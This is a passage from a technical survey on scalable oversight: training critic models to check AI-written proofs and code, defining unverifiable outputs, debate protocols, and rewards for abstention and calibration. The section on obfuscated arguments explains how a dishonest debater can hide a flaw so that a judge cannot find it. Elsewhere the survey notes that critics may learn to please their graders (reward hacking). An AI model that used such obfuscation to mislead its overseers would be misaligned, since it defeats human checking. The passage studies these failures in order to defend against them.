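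A generator or an expert who relied on such an analysis would waste time on step 12 and leave step 150 as it was. To prevent this, the team had experts read the critic's analyses and score their quality, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. They used these scores to train a second model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The critic's reward then became

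*format* × *score agreement* × *quality of the analysis*.

Because the terms are multiplied, the false complaint about step 12 now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The analyses' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the critic's scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the critic had been trained to get high scores from it. Some of the increase may reflect critiques that the meta-verifier rated highly and an expert would not.

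The new reward also does not require the critic to list every fault. If a proof has two fatal errors, the critic can earn the full reward by describing one of them and giving the proof a score of 0.

### Rewarding explanations as well as verdicts

Two later studies tested the idea of rewarding explanations, with different results. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on about 2,000 expert annotations of university mathematics proofs. The experts read each proof to the end, because the first mistake in a model-written proof is often harmless. They separated fatal errors from recoverable ones and suggested corrections. A language model then compared each of the critic's analyses with the expert's, partly by how many of the errors it covered. This comparison is easier than judging an analysis without an expert's notes, and the model's judgements agreed with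 experts' 96.7% of the time.

The team added one change at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs that they had left out of training:

| Version of the critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the explanation too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert-annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
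| With repaired proofs as sound examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if all eight runs accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% |

Rewarding the explanation helped the critic reject about five percentage points more of the flawed proofs without accepting fewer sound ones, though the test set was so small that this gain could be partly luck. Adding repaired proofs to the training data improved the critic much more. The team had chosen difficult proofs for expert review, and most of them contained errors, so training on more of them made the critic reject too many proofs. To balance the data, the team had models correct flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models judged sound.

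Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, saw little benefit from a meta-verifier. They did not have DeepSeek's, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to grade the critic's feedback. Unlike DeepSeek, they measured how often a generator reached the right answer after revising its work in response to the feedback. Their result is compatible with DeepSeek's. GPT-5.2 had not been trained on experts' ratings of critiques and had no expert's notes to compare against, and the method may depend on one or the other.

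### Labelling new proofs automatically

As DeepSeek's generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. The team first helped the experts by showing them several of the critic's analyses of each proof. It then automated the labelling, on the grounds that many analyses are more likely to catch a flaw than one, and that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. The procedure has three settings, *n*, *m* and *k*:

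1. The critic analyzes the proof *n* times independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes *m* checks of whether the fault is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The procedure finds the lowest score that any analysis gave. If at least *k* of the analyses with that score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the proof gets a label of 1.
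5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, and the analyses of a 200-step proof come out as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Analysis | Score | Reported fault | Checks confirming it | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | None | – | – |
| 4 | 0.5 | Step 31 lacks a justification | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5 | Step 31 lacks a justification | 3 of 5 | Yes |
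| 6 | 0 | Step 150 omits the case *x* = 0 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 0 | Step 150 omits the case *x* = 0 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | Step 88 uses a false identity | 1 of 5 | No |

The lowest score is 0, and two of the three analyses that gave it are valid, so the proof gets a label of 0. The process takes 8 analyses and 25 checks but no expert time. If the checks had rejected analysis 7 as well, only one valid analysis would have supported a 0. The proof would then have gone to an expert or been dropped, even though two valid analyses supported a 0.5. If the checks had rejected all five reports, the proof would have received a 1.

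This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but do not give an agreement rate.

The procedure works best on flaws that the critic finds some of the time. If each of eight independent analyses has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, all eight will miss it only about 6% of the time. If the chance is 2%, all eight will miss it about 85% of the time. The flawed proof then usually gets a label of 1, and the next round of training rewards the critic for passing it. Automatic labelling can thus teach the critic to reliably find flaws it used to catch only occasionally, but it can also reinforce its tendency to miss others. Sending some of the proofs labelled 1 to experts would show how often flawed proofs get that label.

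### Critics trained without expert reviews

Some developers avoid the cost of expert reviews by using another way to judge correctness. To avoid extensive human annotation, *ProofVerifier* (2026) uses a large "silver" set of training labels that people audited, which keeps it close to expert review. Other methods use a proof checker, an answer key or a worked solution.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic on proof steps labelled with the help of the proof-checking language Lean. A Claude model wrote each step in both ordinary mathematical language and Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. If Lean rejected a step, another model call judged whether the mathematics was wrong or only the Lean code. This produced 152,005 labelled steps with no human annotation. The critic was trained only on the ordinary-language steps, so it can check proofs that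 have no Lean version.

They compared this critic with one trained in the same way on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in short mathematical solutions with final answers. The Lean-trained critic did better on four of five tests, including Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions, where it scored 72.8% against 63.1%. This does not show that Lean's labels are better than an expert's, because the researchers could not determine how much of the gain came from training on proofs instead of short solutions.

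Lean's labels also contain errors. In an early audit, a Claude model disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The team removed the categories of failure that mostly reflected bad Lean code. Even in the two largest remaining categories, the auditing model judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used answer keys to train a critic. A generator answers a mathematical question, the critic comments, and the generator revises its answer. Rewarding the critic when the revised answer was correct made it too cautious, so it left wrong answers unchanged. Giving more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for preserving a right one led the critic to make the generator abandon correct answers. Neither reward directly measured whether the critic had judged the original answer correctly.

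Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second, it earns a reward when the revised answer is correct and a smaller one for judging the original answer correctly. A further term penalizes it for drifting far from the first-stage critic. On a standard set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter generator was right 45.7% of the time alone and 58.4% of the time with this critic's help. The critic judged the original answers correctly 85.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a critic only fine-tuned on example critiques.

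Wu and Raghunathan's method, Self-Trained Verification, uses correct worked solutions to train a critic. A model that can't find the flaw in an attempted solution can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct one. The same model plays two roles, a teacher that sees the correct solution and a student that does not. As the student writes a critique, training shifts its probabilities for each next word toward the teacher's. The student also gets a reward for judging correctly whether the attempt reached the right answer. The method needs correct solutions only during training.

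With feedback from this critic, an 8-billion-parameter generator eventually solved 27.4% of a set of hard mathematical problems, compared with 20.6% with feedback from an untrained critic of the same size. On the hardest science questions, its success rate rose from 1.5% without a critic to 21.0% with one. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's critiques did not help. The researchers suggest that the student had only learned to continue the teacher's text and did poorly when it had to continue its own. Fine-tuning on an expert's written reviews did work for Ye and Benton, so the problem may depend on the model and the task.

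| System | Standard of truth | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Planted bugs and contractors' ratings | Bugs that contractors neither plant nor recognize |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores, later the critic's own confirmed findings | Flaws that experts, or repeated runs of the critic, overlook |
| LeanPRM | Whether Lean accepts the matching formal step | Sound steps with faulty Lean code |
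| Critique-RL | Whether the final answer is correct | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Self-Trained Verification | A correct solution and its final answer | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |

These alternatives are cheap where they apply, but none can replace expert review in every case. A new proof of an open problem has no worked solution to compare it with, and checking a final answer doesn't show whether a proof is valid. Lean can check any proof that someone can translate into it, but not an experiment plan or a safety assessment.

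### What a critic copies from its reviewers

A critic trained on expert reviews learns both what the experts notice and what they let pass. On Kong and colleagues' larger test set, GPT-5.5, which had no training on their experts' reviews, wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For instance, it treated a conventional omission or an unimportant choice of notation as a serious error. Experts who separate fatal errors from recoverable ones can teach a critic to avoid this.

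The critic also learns the reviewers' conventions, which may not suit another task. The critic trained on PRM800K beat the Lean-trained critic on only one of the five tests, ProcessBench. That test counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid, while LeanPRM's labels are stricter. Under DeepSeek's grading rules, a proof that cites a result from a paper must also prove that result. This rule makes sense for competition problems, but a critic that applied it to a research paper would flag almost every citation.

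Reviewers' omissions are harder to notice. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, because mentioning them seldom earned a reward. Planted bugs are also more severe on average than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself, and harder for people to spot. A critic trained on them may become better at finding the errors that contractors think of than the errors that generators make.

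Random reviewer mistakes matter less than others because training on many reviews can average them out. Suppose four in five experts notice a certain kind of missing case and score the proof 0, while the fifth overlooks it and gives a 1. With DeepSeek's score reward, a critic that always gives such proofs 0 receives 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for always giving 0.5 and 0.2 for always giving 1. A critic that can recognize the missing case therefore learns to report it every time, and becomes more reliable than the experts whose reviews it trained on.

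If only one in five experts notices the missing case, the averages are reversed, and the critic gets the most reward by giving every such proof a 1. It then catches none of these errors, although its reviewers caught a fifth of them. Having several experts discuss each proof before scoring it could help, because an expert who notices the gap can point it out to the others.

### Whether a critic can exceed its reviewers

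A critic can become better than the people who trained it through averaging, and also because people can recognize a good critique that they could not have written. If a critic samples many critiques and reviewers reward the best ones, it can learn to find bugs that the reviewers would have missed. The critic's original training data may also cover subjects that the reviewers don't know. McAleese and colleagues found, for example, that contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge of a particular Python library.

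CriticGPT provides some evidence for this, since it caught more planted bugs than contractors from the pool that trained it. But ChatGPT, without the special training, also caught substantially more than the contractors did. Most of CriticGPT's advantage over people may therefore have come from the underlying model rather than from its training on reviews. McAleese and colleagues also consider it "surely possible" to find people who would do better than the models, and attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to their shorter reviews.

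In a harder test, the team gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems. In each pair, one solution had passed a set of automatic tests and the other had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Critiques from an early critic, which did not use the search procedure, did not significantly help them. The team had needed many attempts to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but gave the critic only one attempt to find the fault. More computing power for the critic might have changed the result, but the team did not study this in detail.

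Testing whether a critic is better than its reviewers requires a standard that doesn't depend on them, such as planted bugs or automatic tests. Kong and colleagues found that their critic did better than GPT-5.5, but they counted every disagreement with their experts as the critic's mistake, so finding a real error that an expert had missed would have lowered its score. The held-out proofs could also be for problems the critic had seen in training, so the result shows that it can judge new proofs, but not necessarily proofs for new problems.

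Trębacz and colleagues had the same difficulty when they measured recall on code problems that people had already confirmed. If their reviewer found something new when given more time, the test could not show whether it was right, so someone has to examine the new findings. In everyday use at OpenAI, the engineers who wrote the code do this as part of their work, and they change the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of these comments presumably point out bugs that no person would have caught, but the figure does not show how many, or how many bugs both the reviewer and the engineers missed.

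## What it means for an output to be unverifiable

Whether someone can check an output depends on who they are and how much time they have. A mathematician might be able to check a 200-step proof in a day, but not in ten minutes. Experts therefore need a consistent rule for when to mark a step "cannot verify", or a critic trained on their reviews will learn a mixture of their habits.

An output is unverifiable for a given checker and budget if the checker uses the whole budget without establishing that the output is correct or finding a definite error. The checker may be an expert, a critic model, or both together, with whatever tools they have. The budget covers time, money and computing power.

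Few reviews give certainty, so the definition also needs a standard for "established". *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets one for a person who questions an AI model about a claim before deciding whether to accept it. The probability that the person accepts the claim must be at most *δ* if the claim is false, and at least 1 − *γ* if it is true and the model is honest. A hospital might want a *δ* of one in a thousand, while someone choosing a restaurant could tolerate one in five.

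### Wrong, improbable, ill-posed and disputed outputs

An unverifiable output may be right or wrong, but the critic can't determine which. If a critic finds a fatal error at step 12 of a proof, it can reject the proof without checking the rest. If it reaches step 200 and still can't determine whether step 90 is correct, the proof is unverifiable for that critic.

Improbable outputs can be easy to verify. Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of four others, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Conversely, if a generator's proofs are right 95% of the time, its next proof is probably right even if nobody has time to check it.

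An output can be unverifiable because the question is ill-posed. For example, "Is *x*² an increasing function?" has different answers for positive and negative numbers, so someone has to clarify the question before anyone can grade an answer.

Experts may also disagree after reading all the evidence, and more time may not help. Some fact-checking datasets therefore have separate labels for missing and conflicting evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated fact-checker on one such dataset and two others.

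They also found that a "cannot verify" verdict can be a mistake. In a version of the test where evidence was easy to find, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence did settle. In 33 of these cases, the model had all the necessary evidence. It gave no definite verdict in 15 of them, and in the other 18 it reached one that the system's automatic validation rules overturned. A cannot-verify flag may therefore be due more to the checker than to the output.

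### Claims that a reviewer can settle

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, propose a way to grade answers that people can't fully check. A critic has to make a specific claim about what is wrong and support it with a "witness", evidence that someone can check by reading only a small part of the answer. There are three kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the critic has to show | Result if the checker agrees |
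|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A specific error, such as a counterexample to a lemma | The answer fails |
| Ill-posedness | A defect in the question, such as two incompatible readings | The question is void |
| Obscurity | A specific gap that prevents checking within the budget | The answer fails |

A checker with a fixed budget then examines the witness and returns "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". These verdicts apply to the critic's claim, so "rejected" counts in the answer's favor. If the verdict is "unresolved", the answer neither passes nor fails, and the researchers drop the case from their rankings.

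An obscurity claim is more useful than a general complaint that a proof is hard to follow, because it identifies what is missing. A critic can explain a cannot-verify flag in the same way, for example by pointing to a bound used in step 90 that the proof never derives.

Marro and colleagues call an answer "critique-resilient" if a given set of critics, working within a given budget, makes no upheld claim that the answer is incorrect or the question ill-posed. This is a substitute for correctness when nobody has an answer key, but a stronger critic may later find an error these critics missed. The formal definition doesn't mention obscurity, so an obscure answer can meet it and still fail under the scoring rules.

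They tried the scheme with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote a question and a proposed answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The researchers discarded 81 of the 352 questions because the model could not produce a well-posed question with an answer that survived criticism after several attempts. The other seven models then tried each remaining question, and the model that wrote it either accepted or criticized their answers. Models not involved in a dispute judged the criticisms, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the cases on which those models disagreed.

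The published totals imply these results for the 1,897 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No answer | 78 |
| Answer accepted by the question's author | 1,201 |
| Answer criticized, criticism upheld | 593 |
| Answer criticized, criticism rejected | 25 |

The authors criticized about a third of the answers, and the judges upheld 96% of these criticisms. That suggests high precision, although other AI models made most of the rulings. The 96% figure does not measure how many errors the critics missed.

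The experiment provides little evidence about unverifiable answers. Critics could call an answer incorrect, incomplete or too obscure to check, but the summary figures combine all three. In the main experiment, people had to rule on only one claim that a question was ill-posed. Every attempt in the table ended in a win for one side, so the judges could evidently handle the questions.

Some wrong answers survived. GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and found that 160 pairs, or 4.2%, contradicted each other. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Among the four strongest models, the contradiction rate was 0.4% or less for each pair of models. But the comparison cannot detect a mistake that two models share.

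Even narrow claims took people roughly half an hour each to judge. They spent about 90 hours on 186 claims, including those from preliminary trials.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose step 90 of a correct proof relies on a lemma that the generator neither proves nor cites. An expert with a day to spare might prove the lemma herself, so the proof is verifiable for her. A critic that cannot do that much work should make an obscurity claim that names the lemma. If the generator then adds a one-page proof of the lemma, the critic may be able to verify the whole argument. The flag applies to the argument as written and does not imply that the theorem is doubtful.

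A computation that is too long to repeat may still be verifiable. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (tables of numbers) by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test checks the result by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers, which takes only a few million operations. Each test catches a wrong product at least half the time, so five tests miss it at most about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use this example to show that a person might reliably do several small checks when one large check would be too demanding. But a generator's claim that it searched a trillion cases and found no counterexample is unverifiable unless there is a shorter proof or a way to repeat the search, because spot checks would probably miss a single counterexample.

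When a generator's research conclusion rests on judgement, a reviewer may be able to verify only part of it. She can check that two thirds of the published studies report a benefit from a drug, but whether those studies justify prescribing it may depend on how she weighs side effects. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to statements that are definitely true or false. If experts disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently, reporting the disagreement is more informative than flagging the conclusion as unverifiable.

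An argument may also be correct but use concepts that no reviewer knows. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, notes that experts are justifiably confident of many things they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable amount of time. Experts' concepts make their arguments short, and their trust in those concepts may come from experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI, where an argument that is short for the AI may be too long for it to write out in human terms. Today's reviewers cannot verify such an output, but people who had spent a year learning the new concepts might be able to. If the argument is a proof and comes with a Lean version, software can check it now.

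### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes a checker has good reason to believe that an argument contains a flaw but can't find it. When Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct such an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be the product of two primes, although nobody has published the factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, and supports this with two subclaims:

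1. It has no such factor below some number *X*.
2. It has no such factor above *X*.

A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one subclaim must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which subclaim was false could use that to factor the number. Dividing the ranges further gives a longer argument in which almost every subclaim is true.

A debater can do something similar in ordinary language without knowing where the flaw will be. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then assumes it is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, but neither debater may know which are false.

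The judge cannot reject all arguments of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. An honest argument may be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must contain a flaw. In some honest arguments about the physics questions, the judge had to be at least 99% confident in individual steps to reach the right verdict. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument is trustworthy only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws.

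They do not expect the RSA example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that a proof of the primality test is easier to check. Cases without such an obvious difference are more worrying.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve the problem by giving the second debater an easier job. It no longer has to find the flaw and only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate works as follows:

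1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for each possible answer. The prover earns more if the estimator considers its answer likely.
2. The prover breaks its answer into subclaims.
3. The estimator forecasts which subclaims are true, including how their truth is related.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and may bet that its probability is too high or too low.
5. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

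At each stage, the prover gains points if the estimator's probability is wrong in the direction the prover named and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction.

Suppose a false answer rests on ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. It also forecasts that exactly one is false, so it can consistently give the answer a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover doesn't benefit from the flaw staying hidden.

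An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and people judge the simplest claims correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong, where *ρ* is modest.

For example, if a conclusion requires a majority of studies and two thirds support it, *ρ* is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. For a 200-step proof that needs every step, *ρ* is 200, so even a 0.5% chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to contain a flaw.

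A dishonest prover gains nothing on average by using an unstable argument, because the estimator can still win. But an honest prover also loses if it can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, because the method cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The published bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each stage. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee against dishonest provers applies on average over many questions, so it doesn't certify any single answer. The 2026 revision corrects a mistake in the original definition of stability that invalidated the main theorem.

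*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a challenger and gives a guarantee for each question. The challenger can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose the prover names two thirds of the papers in a field as supporting a conclusion, but fewer than half of the field's papers do. At least a quarter of the named papers must then be false examples, so a random pick has at least a 25% chance of exposing one. If the prover instead names 50 papers out of 99, one false example could overturn the majority, so the prover loses for making too sensitive an argument, even if all 50 are genuine.

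The number of repetitions needed grows roughly as *ρ*^*d*, where *d* is the number of stages. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgements and cannot exploit any pattern in them. Repeatedly halving a 200-step proof gives *ρ* = 2 and about eight stages, so this kind of debate needs roughly 2⁸ = 256 repetitions and saves nothing over checking every step.

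Little evidence exists about how prover-estimator debate works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator, on reading-comprehension questions. The models did not learn to argue truthfully, and settled into strategies that were uninformative or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But these small models sometimes failed even to give a valid probability, so the result may not apply to much stronger ones.

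### Whether to treat unverifiable outputs as failures

These methods reject some true claims because they cannot verify them. Zhang and colleagues likewise reject a claim by default when the budget runs out. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. People should rely on an output only if they have good grounds to think it is correct, and an inconclusive review does not provide them.
2. Checkers cannot reliably tell sound unverifiable outputs from flawed ones.
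3. Relying on a flawed output does more harm than doing without a sound one.
4. Generators have some control over how checkable their work is, and if obscure work passes, training will encourage them to produce more of it.

If all four hold, a developer should treat an unverifiable output as a failure.

Evidence from outside the review can also give reason to trust an output. If experts spend extra time checking a random sample of flagged proofs and find that 98% are sound, that is some reason to trust the rest. But the sample cannot include proofs that no expert could check however much time they had, and the rate may change as the generator changes.

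The evidence that sound and flawed outputs look alike is strongest for long arguments where every step matters. In other cases, such as the RSA example, the checker may have useful clues.

Whether to reject an unverifiable output depends on whether accepting or rejecting it would do more harm in that use. Rejecting makes sense for a change to a hospital's software, but not for a list of research ideas that people will test anyway. Ignoring a warning may be more dangerous than acting on it, as when a model reports a possible security hole that nobody can confirm or rule out.

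The premise about incentives applies when the generator could have written something clearer, for example by including the proof of a lemma it left out. If the output relies on concepts that nobody else knows, a short explanation may not have been possible.

When an output cannot be verified, there is a stronger case for withholding trust than for recording it as wrong. Rejecting a proof does not imply that the theorem is false, since there may be no verifiable argument for either the theorem or its negation.

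The most obvious objection to a strict rule is that it rejects some true results. Zhang and colleagues show that adding more checks can make this worse, because a reviewer may make a mistake in any of them. Suppose each check has a 25% chance of exposing a false claim, and a reviewer wrongly fails a true claim on 3% of checks. A claim must then pass 11 checks in a row to bring the chance of accepting a false one below 5%, but a true claim passes all 11 only about 72% of the time.

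Some of these losses are temporary, because the developer can ask the generator for a clearer argument, escalate the output to an expert, or keep the result as a conjecture until someone can check it. This takes more reviewing time, which the critic was meant to save, and it doesn't help if no argument for the output is short enough to check.

Another objection is that the rule penalizes difficult subjects. Suppose a generator's proofs are equally sound in elementary algebra and a new area of geometry, but the critic cannot verify 2% of the algebra proofs and 40% of the geometry proofs. Counting the unverified proofs as failures would make the generator look far worse at geometry and, if the score is used in training, reward it for avoiding the subject. Dropping the unresolved cases, as Marro and colleagues do, avoids this penalty but leaves a score based only on the work that was easier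 to check.

A developer can instead allow larger budgets for harder subjects, compare outputs only within a subject, or make the penalty for an unverifiable output smaller than the penalty for an error. Each option penalizes the generator less for difficult work, but also less for unnecessary obscurity. To balance the two, the developer needs to know how often flagged work in each field is sound, which again requires experts to review some of it.

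## How a critic can signal that it cannot rule out errors

A cannot-verify flag sends work to an expert, so a critic should raise one only when the expected harm from acting on its best guess outweighs the effort of a review. The expected harm depends on how likely an error is and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

### When a flag is worth its cost

Suppose a critic reads one step of a proof and puts the probability of an error at *q*. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *r* the cost of an expert review that settles the matter. The expected costs are:

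| Verdict | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pass | *q* × *M* |
| Error found | (1 − *q*) × *F* |
| Cannot verify | *r* |

Flagging an output has a lower expected loss than passing it when *q* is above *r*/*M*, and a lower expected loss than reporting an error when *q* is below 1 − *r*/*F*. The critic should therefore flag whenever *q* is between these two values.

With *M* = 100, *F* = 10 and *r* = 2, the range runs from 0.02 to 0.80. If *q* is 0.3, the expected loss is 30 for a pass, 7 for reporting an error and 2 for a flag. The range starts so low because the loss from a missed error is very large, so even a step that is 95% likely to be sound should go to the expert.

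If the critic had only two verdicts, it should switch from passing to reporting an error at *q* = *F*/(*M* + *F*), or about 0.09. Either verdict then has an expected loss of about 9.1, which is the most a review could prevent. If the review itself adds a larger loss than that, the critic should never flag.

The expert may also be unable to tell whether a flagged step is sound. Suppose she can settle only half of the flagged steps, and the ones she can't settle are no more or less likely to be sound as a result. The developer then pays for two reviews per settled step, so the effective cost of a review doubles to 4 and the range shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.60. In general, *r* becomes *r*/*s*, where *s* is the share of flagged steps that experts can settle. In this example, expert review is never worth its cost once *s* falls below about 22%.

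If no expert can settle any of them, the developer can still decline to rely on a flagged step. The flag then means "do not rely on this" instead of "ask an expert", and the loss from doing without the step replaces *r*. If that loss is 5, the critic should flag between 0.05 and 0.50.

This is a version of Chow's 1970 reject rule. In its simplest form, every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a penalty of *c*. The rule is to decline when the probability of an error lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. The penalty *c* must be below 0.5, because otherwise guessing is at least as good. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule does not need an exact probability. With *c* = 0.2, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96.

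The critic's probability estimate must fall on the correct side of each threshold. In the proof example, a critic that estimates 1% when the true figure is 5% will pass a step it should have flagged. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is unsuitable when the probabilities are estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reports that thresholds chosen by minimizing the total cost on real data have worked better.

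Some developers don't use a third verdict. The proof checker in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical computer science, is instructed to reject a proof if any step the proof depends on is uncertain. This guards against missed errors, but readers can't tell from a rejection whether the checker found a mistake or only had a doubt. Under the penalties above, reporting an error in a step that is 97% likely to be sound also incurs an average penalty of 9.7, almost five times the penalty for a flag.

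### Rewards for admitting doubt

A critic trained by reinforcement learning will flag only if flagging earns it more than guessing. The reward that Shao and colleagues used for DeepSeekMath-V2, 1 − |*predicted score* − *expert score*|, gives it no reason to. Suppose the critic believes that an expert will score a proof 0 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise. If it predicts a score of *a*, it earns on average

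*q* + (1 − 2*q*) × *a*.

This is a straight line in *a*, so the best prediction is always at one end. If *q* is 0.4, predicting 1 earns 0.6, predicting 0.5 earns 0.5, and predicting 0 earns 0.4. The critic therefore gives the proof full marks, just as it would if *q* were 0.01.

More generally, the critic maximizes its expected reward under this scheme by reporting the median of its beliefs about the score. That median can be 0.5 when the critic is unsure, for instance if it assigns probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. But the graders use 0.5 for proofs with minor errors, so a reader who sees a 0.5 could not tell whether the critic is unsure or is confident that the proof has minor errors.

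One remedy is to add the third verdict and penalize the critic for each outcome by as much as that outcome harms the developer. In the proof example, the reward is 0 for a correct verdict, −100 for a missed error, −10 for a false alarm and −2 for a flag. The critic then maximizes its expected reward by flagging exactly when *q* is between 0.02 and 0.80.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies a similar reward to models that answer questions. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. Abstaining has the higher expected score whenever the model's confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), so a λ of 4 sets the threshold at 80%. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common choice of λ = 1 sets it at 50%. At that threshold, a critic that chooses between "right" and "wrong" would never gain by abstaining, because the likelier verdict always has a probability of at least 50%.

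Three-way rewards can also fail during training because, according to *KARL* (2026), they often drive models to abstain on every question. The training algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same question. If the model always abstains, every attempt earns the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and favors rewarding the model for correct answers and accurate confidence instead.

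The usual measure of accurate confidence is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better, and because the gap is squared, a critic gets the lowest average score by stating the actual chance that its verdict is right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

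A method called RLCR gives the model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. If a critic's verdict has probability *p* of being right and the critic states *p* as its confidence, its average reward is *p*², so it does best by choosing the likelier verdict and stating that verdict's actual probability of being right. Without the reward for correctness, a model that answers open questions could avoid the penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

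Once the critic reports honest probabilities, a few lines of code can compare them with the thresholds *r*/*M* and 1 − *r*/*F* and issue the verdict. If *r*, *M* or *F* changes, the developer can adjust the thresholds without retraining the critic.

### Four sources of the signal

A critic is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its group. If a critic claims 95% confidence in every verdict and is right 75% of the time, its expected calibration error is 0.20.

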